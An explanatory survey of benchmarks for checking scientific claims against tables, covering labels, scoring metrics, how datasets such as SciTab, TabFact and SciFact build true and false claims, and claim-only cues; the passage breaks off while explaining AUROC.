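# Benchmarks for checking scientific claims against tables: how they are built and how hard they are for language models

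## The task, its labels and how answers are scored

Scientific claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence from a research paper, often a table of results, supports a sentence about those results, called the claim. A benchmark for this task is a fixed set of claims, each with its evidence and a correct label, that researchers use to test and compare language models. The label is Supported if the evidence shows the claim to be true and Refuted if it shows the claim to be false. Some benchmarks add a third label, Not Enough Info (NEI), for claims that the evidence does not settle.

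Peer review is one reason to automate the check. Reviewers have to make sure that a paper's claims agree with its tables, and Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* that this takes a lot of time and gets harder as submissions grow. The other reason is misinformation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* that non-experts trust scientific tables but struggle to read them, so false claims about the tables easily go unnoticed.

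### What the model receives

Suppose a paper on parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, contains the following (invented) table. "In domain" means the test sentences come from the same kind of text as the training sentences, and "out of domain" means they come from a different kind.

Caption: Accuracy (%) of three parsers

| Parser | In domain | Out of domain |
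|---|---|---|
| A | 81.2 | 64.0 |
| B | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| C | 83.1 | 69.8 |

A model receives this table and a claim, such as "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain." To check the claim, the model has to find the right column, read 69.8 in C's row and 64.0 in A's, subtract, and compare the difference with 5.8.

*SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the SciTab dataset, defines the task in general form. A table T consists of a caption P and cells T(i, j), where i is the row and j the column. Given T and a claim c, a model F predicts a label y = F(T, c). In the parser table, T(3, 2) is 69.8 if we count only the cells with numbers.

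The notation has no separate symbol for row and column headers, but the claim makes no sense without them, and in real papers they can be the main difficulty. Scientific tables often have two or three levels of headers, so one number falls under several headings. Readers also need the caption of the parser table, because only there can they learn that the numbers are accuracies and that higher is therefore better. Dataset builders have treated captions differently. For *TabFact*, a large dataset of claims about Wikipedia tables, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) withheld the captions from their own models and masked the words in each claim that referred to them. Lu and colleagues consider caption information part of what a model needs, for example to learn that a column headed "Prod." holds productivity figures.

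Some benchmarks make the model find the evidence before judging the claim, but most that use tables from papers provide it. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SciVer* that this is because errors in a search step could cause wrong answers, which would make the score a poorer measure of the model's ability to check claims.

A label describes the relation between a claim and its evidence, not whether the claim is true. If the 69.8 in the parser table were a typo, "C beats A by 5.8 points" would still be Supported. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) chose this narrower question deliberately in *Fact or Fiction*, the paper that introduced the SciFact dataset. They point out that a team of experts would have to carry out a systematic review to settle whether a scientific claim is true.

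### The three labels

Four claims about the parser table show where the labels apply and where they run out.

- "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain." Supported: 69.8 minus 64.0 is 5.8.
- "C is best on both sets." Refuted: B scores higher out of domain.
- "C gains from its larger training set." NEI: the table has no information on training data.
- "C is substantially better than A in domain." Unclear: the gap is 1.9 points, and nothing fixes whether that is substantial.

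The claim that C is best on both sets is half true, because C leads only in domain. Annotators, who assign the correct labels, need a rule for such cases. In *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a dataset that draws on both the text and the tables of Wikipedia, a claim is Supported only if the evidence covers every part of it, but Refuted if the evidence contradicts even one part.

The claim about the training set may well be true, and the paper's text might even confirm it, but it is NEI because the table alone is not enough to settle it. The line between NEI and Refuted is less clear, and two overlapping teams drew it differently in their datasets, using the same example. The claim is "Shakira is Canadian", and the evidence is a Wikipedia sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) told annotators to choose NEI, because a person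 can hold two citizenships and annotators were to set aside their own knowledge of the world. Aly and colleagues thought this label was forced, and had annotators ask whether the claim would mislead someone who had seen the evidence. By that test, the claim is Refuted. Tables raise the same difficulty. If the claim is "The authors tested four parsers" and the table lists three, the claim appears to be false, but the authors may have left one parser out of the table.

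With only two labels, there is no separate neutral label to distinguish from Refuted, so Refuted covers more claims. Chen and colleagues dropped the neutral label from TabFact because their workers disagreed about it and easily confused it with Refuted. In SciVer, which also has two labels, the model is instructed to count a claim as incorrect if evidence is missing or ambiguous. Refuted in SciVer therefore comes close to meaning "not shown to be true", which is a weaker verdict than "shown to be false".

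None of the labels fits the claim with "substantially". Annotators for the SciClaimEval dataset had a separate category for such sentences, "Subjectively Supported", which *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with the phrase "large margin". In *Table-Text Alignment*, Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025) re-examined SciTab's claims and listed subjective adjectives as one of five kinds of ambiguity they found.

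Label names vary from paper to paper. "Entailed" means Supported in several of them, and "unknown", "neutral" and "no info" all mean NEI.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims that the model labels correctly. Accuracy can be misleading when one label is more common than the others. Of the 87,026 claims in FEVEROUS, 49,115 are Supported, so a program that always answered Supported would label 56.4% of them correctly.

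Macro-F1 guards against this. It starts from two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct. Recall is the share of the claims with that correct label that the model finds. The F1 score of the label is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the simple average of these scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

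If a model answers Supported for every claim in a test with 50 Supported and 50 Refuted claims, its accuracy is 50%. For Supported, precision is 50/100 = 0.5 and recall is 50/50 = 1, so F1 is 0.667. F1 for Refuted is 0 because the model never finds a Refuted claim. The macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.333, or 33.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. On the FEVEROUS labels, always answering Supported would give a macro-F1 of only 24.1.

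Random guessing on the balanced two-label test does better than this. Its precision and recall are about 0.5 for both labels, so its macro-F1 is about 50. With three equally common labels, it scores 33.3. Lu and colleagues compare their results with these chance levels. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds that chance macro-F1 is at most one divided by the number of labels, a value reached only when the guesses have the same proportions as the correct labels. A model that strongly favours one answer can therefore score below 50 on a two-label test without systematically choosing the wrong label. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, scored 37.2 on the two-label version of SciTab, which such a preference would be enough to produce.

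Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025) report a real case of such a lean in *MuSciClaims*, a benchmark of claims about scientific figures with 505 examples for each of three labels. When the model Llava-Next answered without first writing an explanation, it recognised 92% of the Supported claims and almost none of the Refuted ones. Its F1 scores were 0.53 for Supported, 0.44 for NEI and 0.01 for Refuted, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, no better than guessing. Its accuracy works out at about 42%, which looks like modest skill next to a chance level of 33.3%.

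Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro-F1". One averages the F1 scores of the labels, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. For Llava-Next, whose average precision was 0.68 and average recall 0.42, the second formula would give 0.52 instead of 0.33, and the score would barely reflect the model's failure on Refuted claims.

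Micro-F1 pools the counts for all labels before computing precision and recall. It equals accuracy when every claim receives exactly one label. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) used it in *SemEval-2021 Task 9* for SEM-TAB-FACTS, a dataset of tables from scientific articles, so scores on that dataset are not directly comparable with macro-F1 on SciTab.

### The chance-adjusted score

Even with the same formula, a score of 65 on a three-label test and a score of 65 on a two-label test are different achievements, because guessing earns 33.3 on the one and 50 on the other. People do not score 100 on these tests either. A chance-adjusted score corrects for both:

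chance-adjusted score = (model score − chance) / (human score − chance)

A value of 0 means performance equal to guessing, and 1 means human-level performance. Research on programs that play Atari video games also normalizes scores this way, because points from different games can't be compared directly. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) uses the same formula, with a random player's score in place of chance, and *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) traces such normalized scores to work from 2013 and 2015.

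SciTab shows what the correction does. GPT-4, the best model that Lu and colleagues tested, had a macro-F1 of 78.2 with two labels and 64.8 with three, while a trained human annotator had 92.4 and 84.7. The adjusted scores are:

- two labels: (78.2 − 50) / (92.4 − 50) = 0.67
- three labels: (64.8 − 33.3) / (84.7 − 33.3) = 0.61

GPT-4's raw score falls by 13.4 points when the NEI label is added. It would have fallen by about 11 points even if GPT-4 had kept its adjusted score of 0.67, because chance and the human score are both lower on the three-label test. Only the remaining two or three points are a loss relative to people.

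The adjusted score can be negative. For example, always answering Supported on a balanced two-label test gives −0.39 when the human score is 92.4. The adjusted score is also only as reliable as the human score in its denominator, which is often a rough estimate. SciTab's two-label human score, for instance, is based on one person and 40 claims.

### The datasets from 2018 to 2026

FEVER (2018) established the three labels on a large scale, with Wikipedia text as evidence. SciFact (2020) applied the task to scientific claims, with abstracts of research papers as evidence. TabFact, which appeared online in 2019 and at a conference in 2020, used tables as evidence. In 2021, FEVEROUS combined text with tables, and SEM-TAB-FACTS used tables from scientific articles. SciTab (2023) paired such tables with claims from the papers themselves.

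Five more followed in 2025 and 2026. SciVer mixes paragraphs, charts and tables, while MuSciClaims uses figures from physics, chemistry and biology. Zhang and colleagues' SciAtomicBench extends table checking to medicine, materials science and finance. SciTabAlign takes part of SciTab and marks which cells settle each claim. SciClaimEval (2026) changes the tables and figures instead of the claims. It was also used for a shared task, a public competition on common data, whose results came out in November 2026.

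| Dataset | Claims | Evidence | Labels | Main score for labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 185,445 | Wikipedia text | 3 | Accuracy, with correct evidence required |
| SciFact | 1,409 | Abstracts | 3 | Micro-F1 |
| TabFact | about 118,000 | Wikipedia tables | 2 | Accuracy |
| FEVEROUS | 87,026 | Wikipedia text and tables | 3 | Label and evidence both correct |
| SEM-TAB-FACTS | 5,715 | Scientific tables | 3 | Micro-F1 |
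| SciTab | 1,225 | Scientific tables | 3 (also run with 2) | Macro-F1 |
| SciVer | 3,000 | Text, charts and tables | 2 | Accuracy |
| MuSciClaims | 1,515 | Figures | 3 | Macro-F1 |
| SciAtomicBench | 2,568 | Tables | 2 | Accuracy |
| SciTabAlign | 372 | Scientific tables | 2 | Macro-F1 |
| SciClaimEval | 1,664 | Tables and figures | 2 | Accuracy and pair accuracy (shared task) |

Pair accuracy, in the last row, is the share of claims for which the model labels both the Supported and the Refuted version correctly.

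### The choices behind a benchmark

Two benchmarks can define the task in the same way and differ a great deal in difficulty, because the definition leaves the builder to decide how to produce the true and false claims. The builder can take true claims from the parser paper, or have them written by a language model or by a paid worker who looks at the parser table. To produce false ones, the builder can change a true claim so that it reads "A beats C by 5.8 points out of domain", or keep the claim and swap the 64.0 and the 69.8 in the table.

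The builder also decides whether to include claims like the one about C's training set, and whether to discard, repair or keep a claim whose truth depends on the meaning of "substantially". The evidence may be a paragraph, a table or a bar chart of the same numbers, and the model may receive a table as an image or as text in a format such as JSON or LaTeX. The builder can score claims individually or in pairs, or ask the model to identify the cells that show whether a claim is true. For "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain", those cells contain 69.8 and 64.0.

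## Who writes the true claims

Different writers could make very different true claims about the invented parser table. A paid worker who sees only the table might write "Parser C has the highest accuracy in domain." The researchers who published the table might have written "Our parser clearly beats the baseline on unfamiliar text", which nobody can check without knowing which parser is theirs and which is the baseline. A language model asked for a difficult claim might write "C's mean accuracy over the two sets exceeds B's by 1.45 points." Some benchmark builders have asked experts to write the claims instead.

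### Workers who write from a table

For TabFact, Chen and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They accepted only people who lived in one of five English-speaking countries and had a long record of accepted work. Each worker received a Wikipedia table with its caption and wrote five true statements about it. In the simple version, which paid $0.45, each statement had to cover a single row and repeat the cell values with little change. In the complex version, which paid $0.75, statements had to cover several rows, for example by counting, averaging or finding a maximum, and rephrase the cell contents. Workers spent 4.2 minutes on the simple job and 6.8 on the complex one, so both paid about $6.50 an hour.

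Chen and colleagues read one random statement from each job. They rejected the whole job if that statement had a typo or a vague word such as "might" or "few", or if checking it required knowledge from outside the table. Other workers then checked all the statements for $0.05 each, and this second pass removed roughly 18% of the true ones.

Aly and colleagues hired the writers for FEVEROUS through a contractor, which tested candidates' English and their ability to summarise a paragraph. Candidates then completed two rounds of ten practice items, and project managers approved 57 of the 141. Each writer saw either a table of 5 to 50 rows or four consecutive sentences from a Wikipedia page, and wrote three claims. The first could use only the table or sentences shown. The second had to include information from elsewhere on the page or from other pages, and the third was an altered version of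 one of the first two. Writers strongly tended to write true claims, so Aly and colleagues assigned the label of the first claim in advance, half Supported and half Refuted. FEVEROUS claims average 25 words, compared with 14 in TabFact.

SEM-TAB-FACTS applied the same idea to tables from journal articles. Wang and colleagues first tried on-demand workers from Appen, another crowd-sourcing platform, but found the quality very poor and switched to workers whom Appen employs by the hour, who could ask questions and receive feedback. Each set of five true and five false statements about a table paid 75 cents. The instructions listed seven types of statement, including counts, superlatives and comparisons, and asked for one of each where possible. Workers were also asked to avoid subjective adjectives such as "best" and statements that can be checked against a single cell.

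This produced about 10,000 statements on 1,000 tables. After a further round of checks on grammar and labels, 4,506 remained in the training set. Most of the discarded statements had bad grammar, because few of the writers were native English speakers. For the development and test sets, which researchers use for tuning and final scoring, three of the dataset's creators corrected the statements themselves.

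Wang and colleagues also included some sentences from the articles, so SEM-TAB-FACTS is not purely crowd-sourced. One of its tables, on links between company boards in East Asia, has both kinds of statement. A crowd worker wrote "The n value is same for Hong Kong and South Korea", which anyone can check by comparing two cells. A sentence from the article reports "considerable variation both across and within countries". To check it, a reader has to work out which numbers show variation and then decide how much variation is considerable.

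### Experts who write or rewrite claims

SciFact's claims begin as sentences in which one paper reports another's finding. Wadden and colleagues picked papers with at least ten citations from well-regarded journals, such as *Cell*, *Nature* and *JAMA*, and sampled sentences that cite them. An annotator saw each sentence in context and rewrote it as up to three claims, each about one aspect of one finding. For example, a sentence that gave both how far coronavirus droplets travel and how long they stay in the air would become two claims. Annotators skipped sentences that reported no specific finding.

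The claim writer did not see the abstract of the cited paper, which later served as the evidence. This is the main difference from TabFact, where the writer sees the evidence while composing the claim and can easily borrow its words. Wadden and colleagues call their claims "natural" for this reason. The writers took the topics and findings from the literature but chose the wording themselves. They were four experts in processing scientific text, fifteen undergraduates in the life sciences and four graduate students.

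Wang and colleagues chose more qualified writers for SciVer because a preliminary study suggested that crowd workers often lack the knowledge for the task. They recruited 18 graduate students in computer science, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications in the relevant subfield, and gave each two hours of individual training. The annotation software picked three charts or tables at random from a paper, along with the paragraphs around them. The student then wrote a true claim that needed at least one of the three and used a prescribed type of reasoning, such as combining several sources or drawing one inference from another. A second expert independently marked the evidence and the label, and the two agreed on 94% of labels. Another expert in the same field checked each example for grammar, relevance and completeness, and 232 of the 3,000 needed revision.

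### Sentences taken from papers

SciTab takes its true claims from SciGen, a dataset made for training programs to describe scientific tables. SciGen, introduced in *Learning to Reason for Text Generation from Scientific Tables* (2021), pairs tables from scientific articles with the passages that describe them. Lu and colleagues started from 1,301 of these descriptions and reduced them in two steps.

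Lu and colleagues first separated claims from other sentences, using a scheme from a workbook on academic writing that sorts sentences about a table into three kinds. Some only give the location of the results ("Figure 7 displays the mean percentile scores"), some highlight key data, such as the highest value or a trend, and some comment on the data by generalising, comparing or explaining. Only the last two kinds count as claims. A graduate student in computer science made the selection alone, because a pilot had shown that a well-trained annotator gets more than 95% of these decisions right. The student kept 872 sentences.

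In the second step, after a training session and a trial, twelve computer science students checked whether the table alone supported each claim. They saw each true claim next to the false version that a language model had made from it. They could report that the table did not support the true claim, that it did not refute the false one, or both. They could use common sense and a small amount of inference, but not the rest of the paper. Two students judged each claim, and two of the paper's authors resolved errors.

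Zhang and colleagues count 457 Supported claims in the finished dataset, so this stage removed nearly half of the 872. About a third of the descriptions passed both steps. In ten cases, the students found that the table did not support what the published paper said, for instance because the numbers did not match.

For MuSciClaims, Lal and colleagues assumed that such errors do not occur, stating in a footnote that they rely on the integrity of the published articles. They searched the results sections of articles in *Nature Physics*, *Cell* and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* for sentences with a reference such as "Fig.", and dropped those that cited several figures or supplementary ones. They checked the rest by hand and kept the 505 that a figure clearly supported. SciTab's ten cases suggest an error rate of about 1% before filtering. At that rate, about five of the 505 sentences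 would be wrong, but the manual filter probably caught some of these errors.

For SciClaimEval, Ho and colleagues searched 180 papers for paragraphs that mention a table or figure and paired every sentence of the paragraph with it. This catches more claims, because the sentence that states the finding often comes after the one that names the table. Many of the other sentences are not claims, and annotators could skip those. Annotators saw each sentence together with the sentences before it, and only clearly supported claims went on to the next stage. All eleven annotators were graduate students or researchers in machine learning and language processing, although 485 of the 1,664 examples come from medical papers.

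### Claims written by a model

SciAtomicBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of people to write the true claims. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a full table and prompted it for precise claims that take several steps to check, such as claims about trends or quantities that a reader has to calculate. The prompts ruled out vague expressions, and people then validated the claims.

The method makes it easy to add new fields. The benchmark has 800 machine-learning claims about SciGen tables, 682 claims about tables from biomedical papers, and 762 about the financial statements of large American companies. For materials science, Zhang and colleagues had only 37 tables, so they generated several claims per table, 324 in total. A person writing about nine different claims per table would probably start to repeat themselves, and a model may too.

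### Were the earlier scientific datasets crowd-sourced?

Lu and colleagues say the claims in earlier scientific datasets, including SciFact and COVID-Fact, were "crowd-sourced rather than collected from real scientific papers". They blame this for bias, a lack of diversity and shallow claims, and present SciTab as a remedy. However, the papers that introduced SciFact and COVID-Fact describe other ways of producing the claims.

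Experts and students in the life sciences wrote SciFact's claims from sentences in real papers. SciTab's annotators, whom Lu and colleagues call experts, were university students with basic knowledge of mathematics and programming, so the two groups' training did not differ much.

*COVID-Fact* (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2021) took its true claims from the existing titles of posts on r/COVID19, a strictly moderated Reddit forum where every post must link to a source such as a research paper or a government report. From 22,646 posts, a program removed questions and titles without a main verb, which left 6,154. Filters for trustworthiness, based for example on readers' votes and on whether the source appeared among the top five Google results for the title, left 1,526. Three volunteer students then read the remaining titles and kept 1,407, of which 1,296 are in the final dataset. Workers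 on Mechanical Turk helped to validate the evidence and to test the method for producing false claims, but they did not write the true ones.

The criticism does hold for TabFact and for SEM-TAB-FACTS, the one earlier dataset built on scientific tables, though its creators corrected the test statements and added sentences from articles. FEVEROUS is a borderline case because its writers were paid to compose claims from evidence in front of them but had passed a demanding selection. Lu and colleagues list both FEVEROUS and SEM-TAB-FACTS under Mechanical Turk, but FEVEROUS used a contractor and SEM-TAB-FACTS used Appen.

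The complaint about SciFact is partly correct. As Lu and colleagues observe, a single sentence from an abstract is enough to check most of its claims. Annotators marked 1,645 sets of sentences as sufficient to justify a label, and 1,542 of these sets contain just one sentence. This is because Wadden and colleagues wanted each claim to state one finding and chose abstracts as evidence, and it has nothing to do with crowd-sourcing.

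### The same models on SciTab and SEM-TAB-FACTS

If crowd-sourced claims are simpler, models should do better on them. In *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents*, Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng (2026) ran four open models on both datasets, with all three labels, as baselines for their own system. The scores below are for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

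| Model | SciTab (macro-F1) | SEM-TAB-FACTS (micro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-235B | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The weakest model does equally badly on both, but the other three do much better on SEM-TAB-FACTS. The gap is 16 points for Qwen-235B, the largest model.

The two columns use different scores, however, because Saha and colleagues followed the custom of each dataset. Micro-F1 gives less weight than macro-F1 does to NEI, the rarest label in SEM-TAB-FACTS. This difference can explain at most 6 of the 16 points. A micro-F1 of 0.89 means about 72 errors on the 653 test claims, and macro-F1 would be lowest if all 72 were NEI claims that the model labelled Supported or Refuted. With 131 NEI claims in the test set, F1 would then be 0.62 for NEI and about 0.93 for each of the other two labels, which gives a macro-F1 of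 0.83.

A gap of at least ten points remains, but the origin of the true claims is only one possible explanation. SciTab's tables come from computer science papers, while those in SEM-TAB-FACTS come from hundreds of journals, and Wang and colleagues filtered out the complicated ones. The two datasets also used different methods to create the Refuted and NEI claims.

The number of reasoning steps also differs, but it is uncertain by how much. Lu and colleagues analysed 100 SciTab claims and counted 4.8 steps on average and 11 at most. They give a maximum of one for SEM-TAB-FACTS, which seems to conflict with the instruction to its writers to avoid single-cell statements. SEM-TAB-FACTS corrected its test set by hand, while any errors in SciTab's labels would lower every model's score on SciTab.

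### Two kinds of claim on tables from one source

Zhang and colleagues make a comparison that removes several of these differences. They ran the same models on SciTab and the machine-learning part of SciAtomicBench, with two labels and accuracy as the score for both. Both use tables from SciGen, but SciTab's true claims come from papers, while GPT-4o wrote those in SciAtomicBench.

| Model | SciTab (%) | SciAtomicBench, machine learning (%) | Difference |
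|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 65.8 | 75.5 | +9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 65.6 | 75.0 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56.1 | 66.6 | +10.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 63.0 | +4.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48.5 | 49.8 | +1.3 |
| Phi-4 (3.8B) | 51.8 | 51.1 | −0.7 |
| TableGPT2-7B | 69.6 | 67.5 | −2.1 |

These results leave out the extra training on 350 examples that Zhang and colleagues gave some of the models, since that training might favour their own benchmark. Qwen-2.5-14B scores almost ten points higher on the model-written claims. With 868 claims in one dataset and 800 in the other, chance variation in the choice of claims accounts for about four points either way, so chance alone doesn't explain this model's difference. The smallest models are close to guessing on both datasets, so their scores can't be used to tell whether one is harder. TableGPT2, a model that specialises in tables,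 is an exception and does slightly better on SciTab.

GPT-4o has the paper's largest gap between scores on model-written claims and on SciTab, but this is also the least reliable of the gaps. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o scores 90.3% on the model-written claims and 55.1% on SciTab. Without it, the SciTab score falls to 49.5%, below the 52.7% it would get by always answering Supported. Yet Lu and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 78.2 for the older GPT-4 on the two-label version of SciTab, and in Zhang and colleagues' own results, the small model Qwen-2.5-14B beats GPT-4o by ten points. GPT-4o's low SciTab scores therefore probably reflect a fault in the prompt or in how the answers were read, more than a real weakness. The 90.3% may also be too high, because GPT-4o wrote the claims it was checking.

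For the other models, the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of where the true claims came from. The two tests use different tables from the same source, and their false claims, about half of each test, were produced in different ways. Zhang and colleagues also asked for claims without vague expressions, whereas many SciTab claims use words like "comparable" and "significantly", on which a model can lose points without misreading a number. But a model may also remember sentences from published papers, which would make SciTab easier than it should be.

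A reasonable estimate is therefore that SciTab is about ten points harder for a mid-sized model of that period. Neither comparison shows how much of this difference comes from harder reasoning and how much from less careful wording.

### Missing context and vague wording

Researchers write the claims in their papers for people who have read the preceding pages. For SciClaimEval, Ho and colleagues had annotators record how much context a reader needs to understand each claim. The claim was clear without context in 1,113 of the 1,664 examples. The reader needed the preceding sentences of the paragraph in 338 examples and the full paper in 213. A model that received only the claim and the table or figure would therefore lack context it needs to fully understand a third of the examples.

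Benchmark builders have dealt with this in different ways. Ho and colleagues supply the preceding sentences with each claim, which helps with the 338 examples but not with the 213. Wang and colleagues reworded the in-text sentences in the SEM-TAB-FACTS test set so that every part could be checked against the table. Lu and colleagues discarded the sentences that needed more than the table.

Rewording and discarding sentences from papers both make the set of claims somewhat less realistic, and realism was the reason for using those sentences. SciTab kept a third of SciGen's descriptions, and these are not a representative sample of how scientists write about tables. They probably lean towards plain comparisons of numbers, because a table can support those on its own.

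Vague wording is harder to exclude without defeating the purpose of the benchmark. TabFact rejected vague claims, which crowd workers can easily avoid writing. But scientists use vague words, and a reviewer should notice when a word like "substantially" overstates a result. Such claims still make poor test items because none of the labels clearly fits them.

Which claims are realistic also depends on who will use the checker. A tool for peer reviewers will check sentences from papers, which the claims in SciTab and SciClaimEval resemble more closely than those in TabFact or SciAtomicBench. A tool against misinformation will mostly check claims by non-scientists. Saakyan and colleagues point out that COVID-Fact contains claims in everyday language, such as "Loss of smell is a symptom of COVID-19", where a scientist might have written about "anosmia and hyposmia". None of the table datasets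 contains claims that members of the public made unprompted.

Crowd-sourced and model-written claims are better suited than sentences from papers to measuring whether a model can read a table and calculate with it. Benchmark builders asked for claims that the table alone can settle, so a wrong answer usually means that the model misread the table or miscalculated. With a sentence from a paper, a wrong answer may also mean that the model did not know what "our method" was, or that it used a different threshold for "comparable" than the annotator did.

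## How false claims are made

A benchmark needs claims that the evidence refutes, but few of the false claims in published papers are known. SciTab's annotators checked 872 sentences from papers and found ten errors. Benchmark builders therefore create their own false claims, nearly always from true ones.

The parser table supports the claim "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain" (69.8 against 64.0). To make the claim false, a person or a language model can rewrite it, or a benchmark builder can change the table.

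### People rewrite the claim

The quickest way to make the parser claim false is to negate it, as in "C does not beat A out of domain." FEVER's annotators altered true claims in several ways, and *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) notes that their negations were trivial, adding only the word "not".

A model can learn to associate phrases such as "did not" with the Refuted label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, searched FEVER for two-word phrases that tend to occur in Refuted claims. In the development set, a third of all claims are Refuted, but the share is 90% among claims containing "did not" and 96% for each of "failed to" and "yet to". These phrases are claim-only cues, which are features of a claim's wording that predict its label without the evidence.

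To measure such cues, researchers train a model on claims and labels without the evidence. If the wording gives no clue to the label, the model should do no better than always guessing the most common one. Schuster and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model, which labelled 61.7% of FEVER's claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) removed the NEI claims and reported 79.1% for a similar model, RoBERTa.

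Some of this success could come from general knowledge, since a model may have learned elsewhere that a claim is false. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler model twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1% with the random ones, so general knowledge explains little of the success.

Later builders tried to prevent these cues. For TabFact, Chen and colleagues had workers rewrite true statements instead of inventing false ones, keeping the style and length and avoiding "not" and "never". A worker might turn the parser claim into "C beats A by 5.8 points in domain", which is false because the in-domain gap is 1.9 points. True and false statements both average 13.8 words. False ones were harder to write well, and the quality check removed 27% of them, compared with 18% of the true ones.

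An expert in natural language processing wrote SciFact's false claims, avoiding obvious negations such as "not". The table compares models that see only the claim with always guessing the most common label on these datasets.

| Dataset | How people made false claims | Claim-only accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | Altered claims, often with "not" | 61.7 | 33.3 |
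| FEVER, two labels | Altered claims, often with "not" | 79.1 | 50 |
| TabFact | Rewrote claims, "not" banned | 50.5 | about 50 |
| FEVEROUS | Altered claims | 58 | 56 |
| SciFact | Rewrote claims, obvious "not" avoided | 44.5 | about 41 |

FEVER is the only one of the four with a large claim-only effect, so people can rewrite claims under sensible rules without leaving strong cues.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless criticise SciFact's Refuted claims. They examined 100 and concluded that 85 simply negated the original by adding words such as "not". This is hard to reconcile with the claim-only model's accuracy of 44.5%. SciFact's development set has 124 Supported, 112 NEI and 64 Refuted claims. If 85% of the Refuted claims contained such words and few others did, a model could pick out about 54 of them, answer Supported for the rest and be right about 59% of the time.

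The appendix to the SciTab paper probably explains the conflict. It puts 85% of the claims in a category called "negation and paraphrasing", which would also include a claim that replaces "increases" with "decreases". Most of SciFact's false claims do appear to be plain reversals of true ones, since only 6 of the 100 involved a wrong calculation. But a reversal is a cue only if its wording differs systematically from that of true claims.

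### A model writes the counter-claim

Lu and colleagues wanted more varied false claims for SciTab and considered human writers costly and prone to leaving cues that a claim is false. They gave each of their 872 true claims to InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, with five varied examples and an instruction to "convey the opposite meaning with minimum edits". They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to a fairly high 0.7 to vary the results.

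For the parser claim, the model might produce "C trails A by 5.8 points out of domain." A small edit keeps the false claim's vocabulary close to the true one's, so a model has fewer words to use as cues.

Students then checked the counter-claims against the tables. Agreement was 0.63 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The finished dataset has 457 Supported claims and 411 Refuted ones, so at least 46 true claims have no counter-claim.

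Lu and colleagues then randomly sampled 60 of the Refuted claims and recorded why each was false. The examples below, about the parser table, are invented.

| Why the claim is false | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation result | 41.7 | "C beats A by 4.8 points out of domain." |
| Wrong approximation word | 33.3 | "B is far ahead of C out of domain." |
| Only partly right | 10.0 | "C is best on both sets." |
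| Value does not match the table | 8.3 | "C reaches 82.1% in domain." |
| Wrong operation | 6.7 | "A beats C out of domain." |

These errors are more varied than SciFact's, and a model has to calculate to catch many of them. A third of the errors depend on approximation words, and these can be as vague as claims with "substantially". However, calling B "far ahead" is clearly wrong when it leads by 0.7 points.

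The paper's example of a wrong approximation word is poor. The claim describes a score of 19.4 as "significantly worse" than 23.3, and Lu and colleagues consider it false because the difference is not significant. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference, and many researchers would call a gap of 3.9 points large. The table also contains neither number. It lists 24.2 for the better system and no result for the other system at the relevant size. The claim still fails, but for a different reason than the one given, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

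### Does the wording of SciTab's claims reveal the label?

Small edits can still leave cues, since a model may make the same kind of edit repeatedly. Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not Routed*, tested for cues in 162 claims derived from SciTab, as a control in a study of how models read charts. They gave a model each claim without its evidence and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from these numbers, and tested it on claims it wasn't trained on.

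They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen Supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen Refuted one. Suppose three Supported claims score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two Refuted claims score 0.7 and 0.2. The Supported claim has the higher score in four of the six possible Supported-Refuted pairs, so AUROC is 4/6, or 67%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not require a cut-off score between the two labels.

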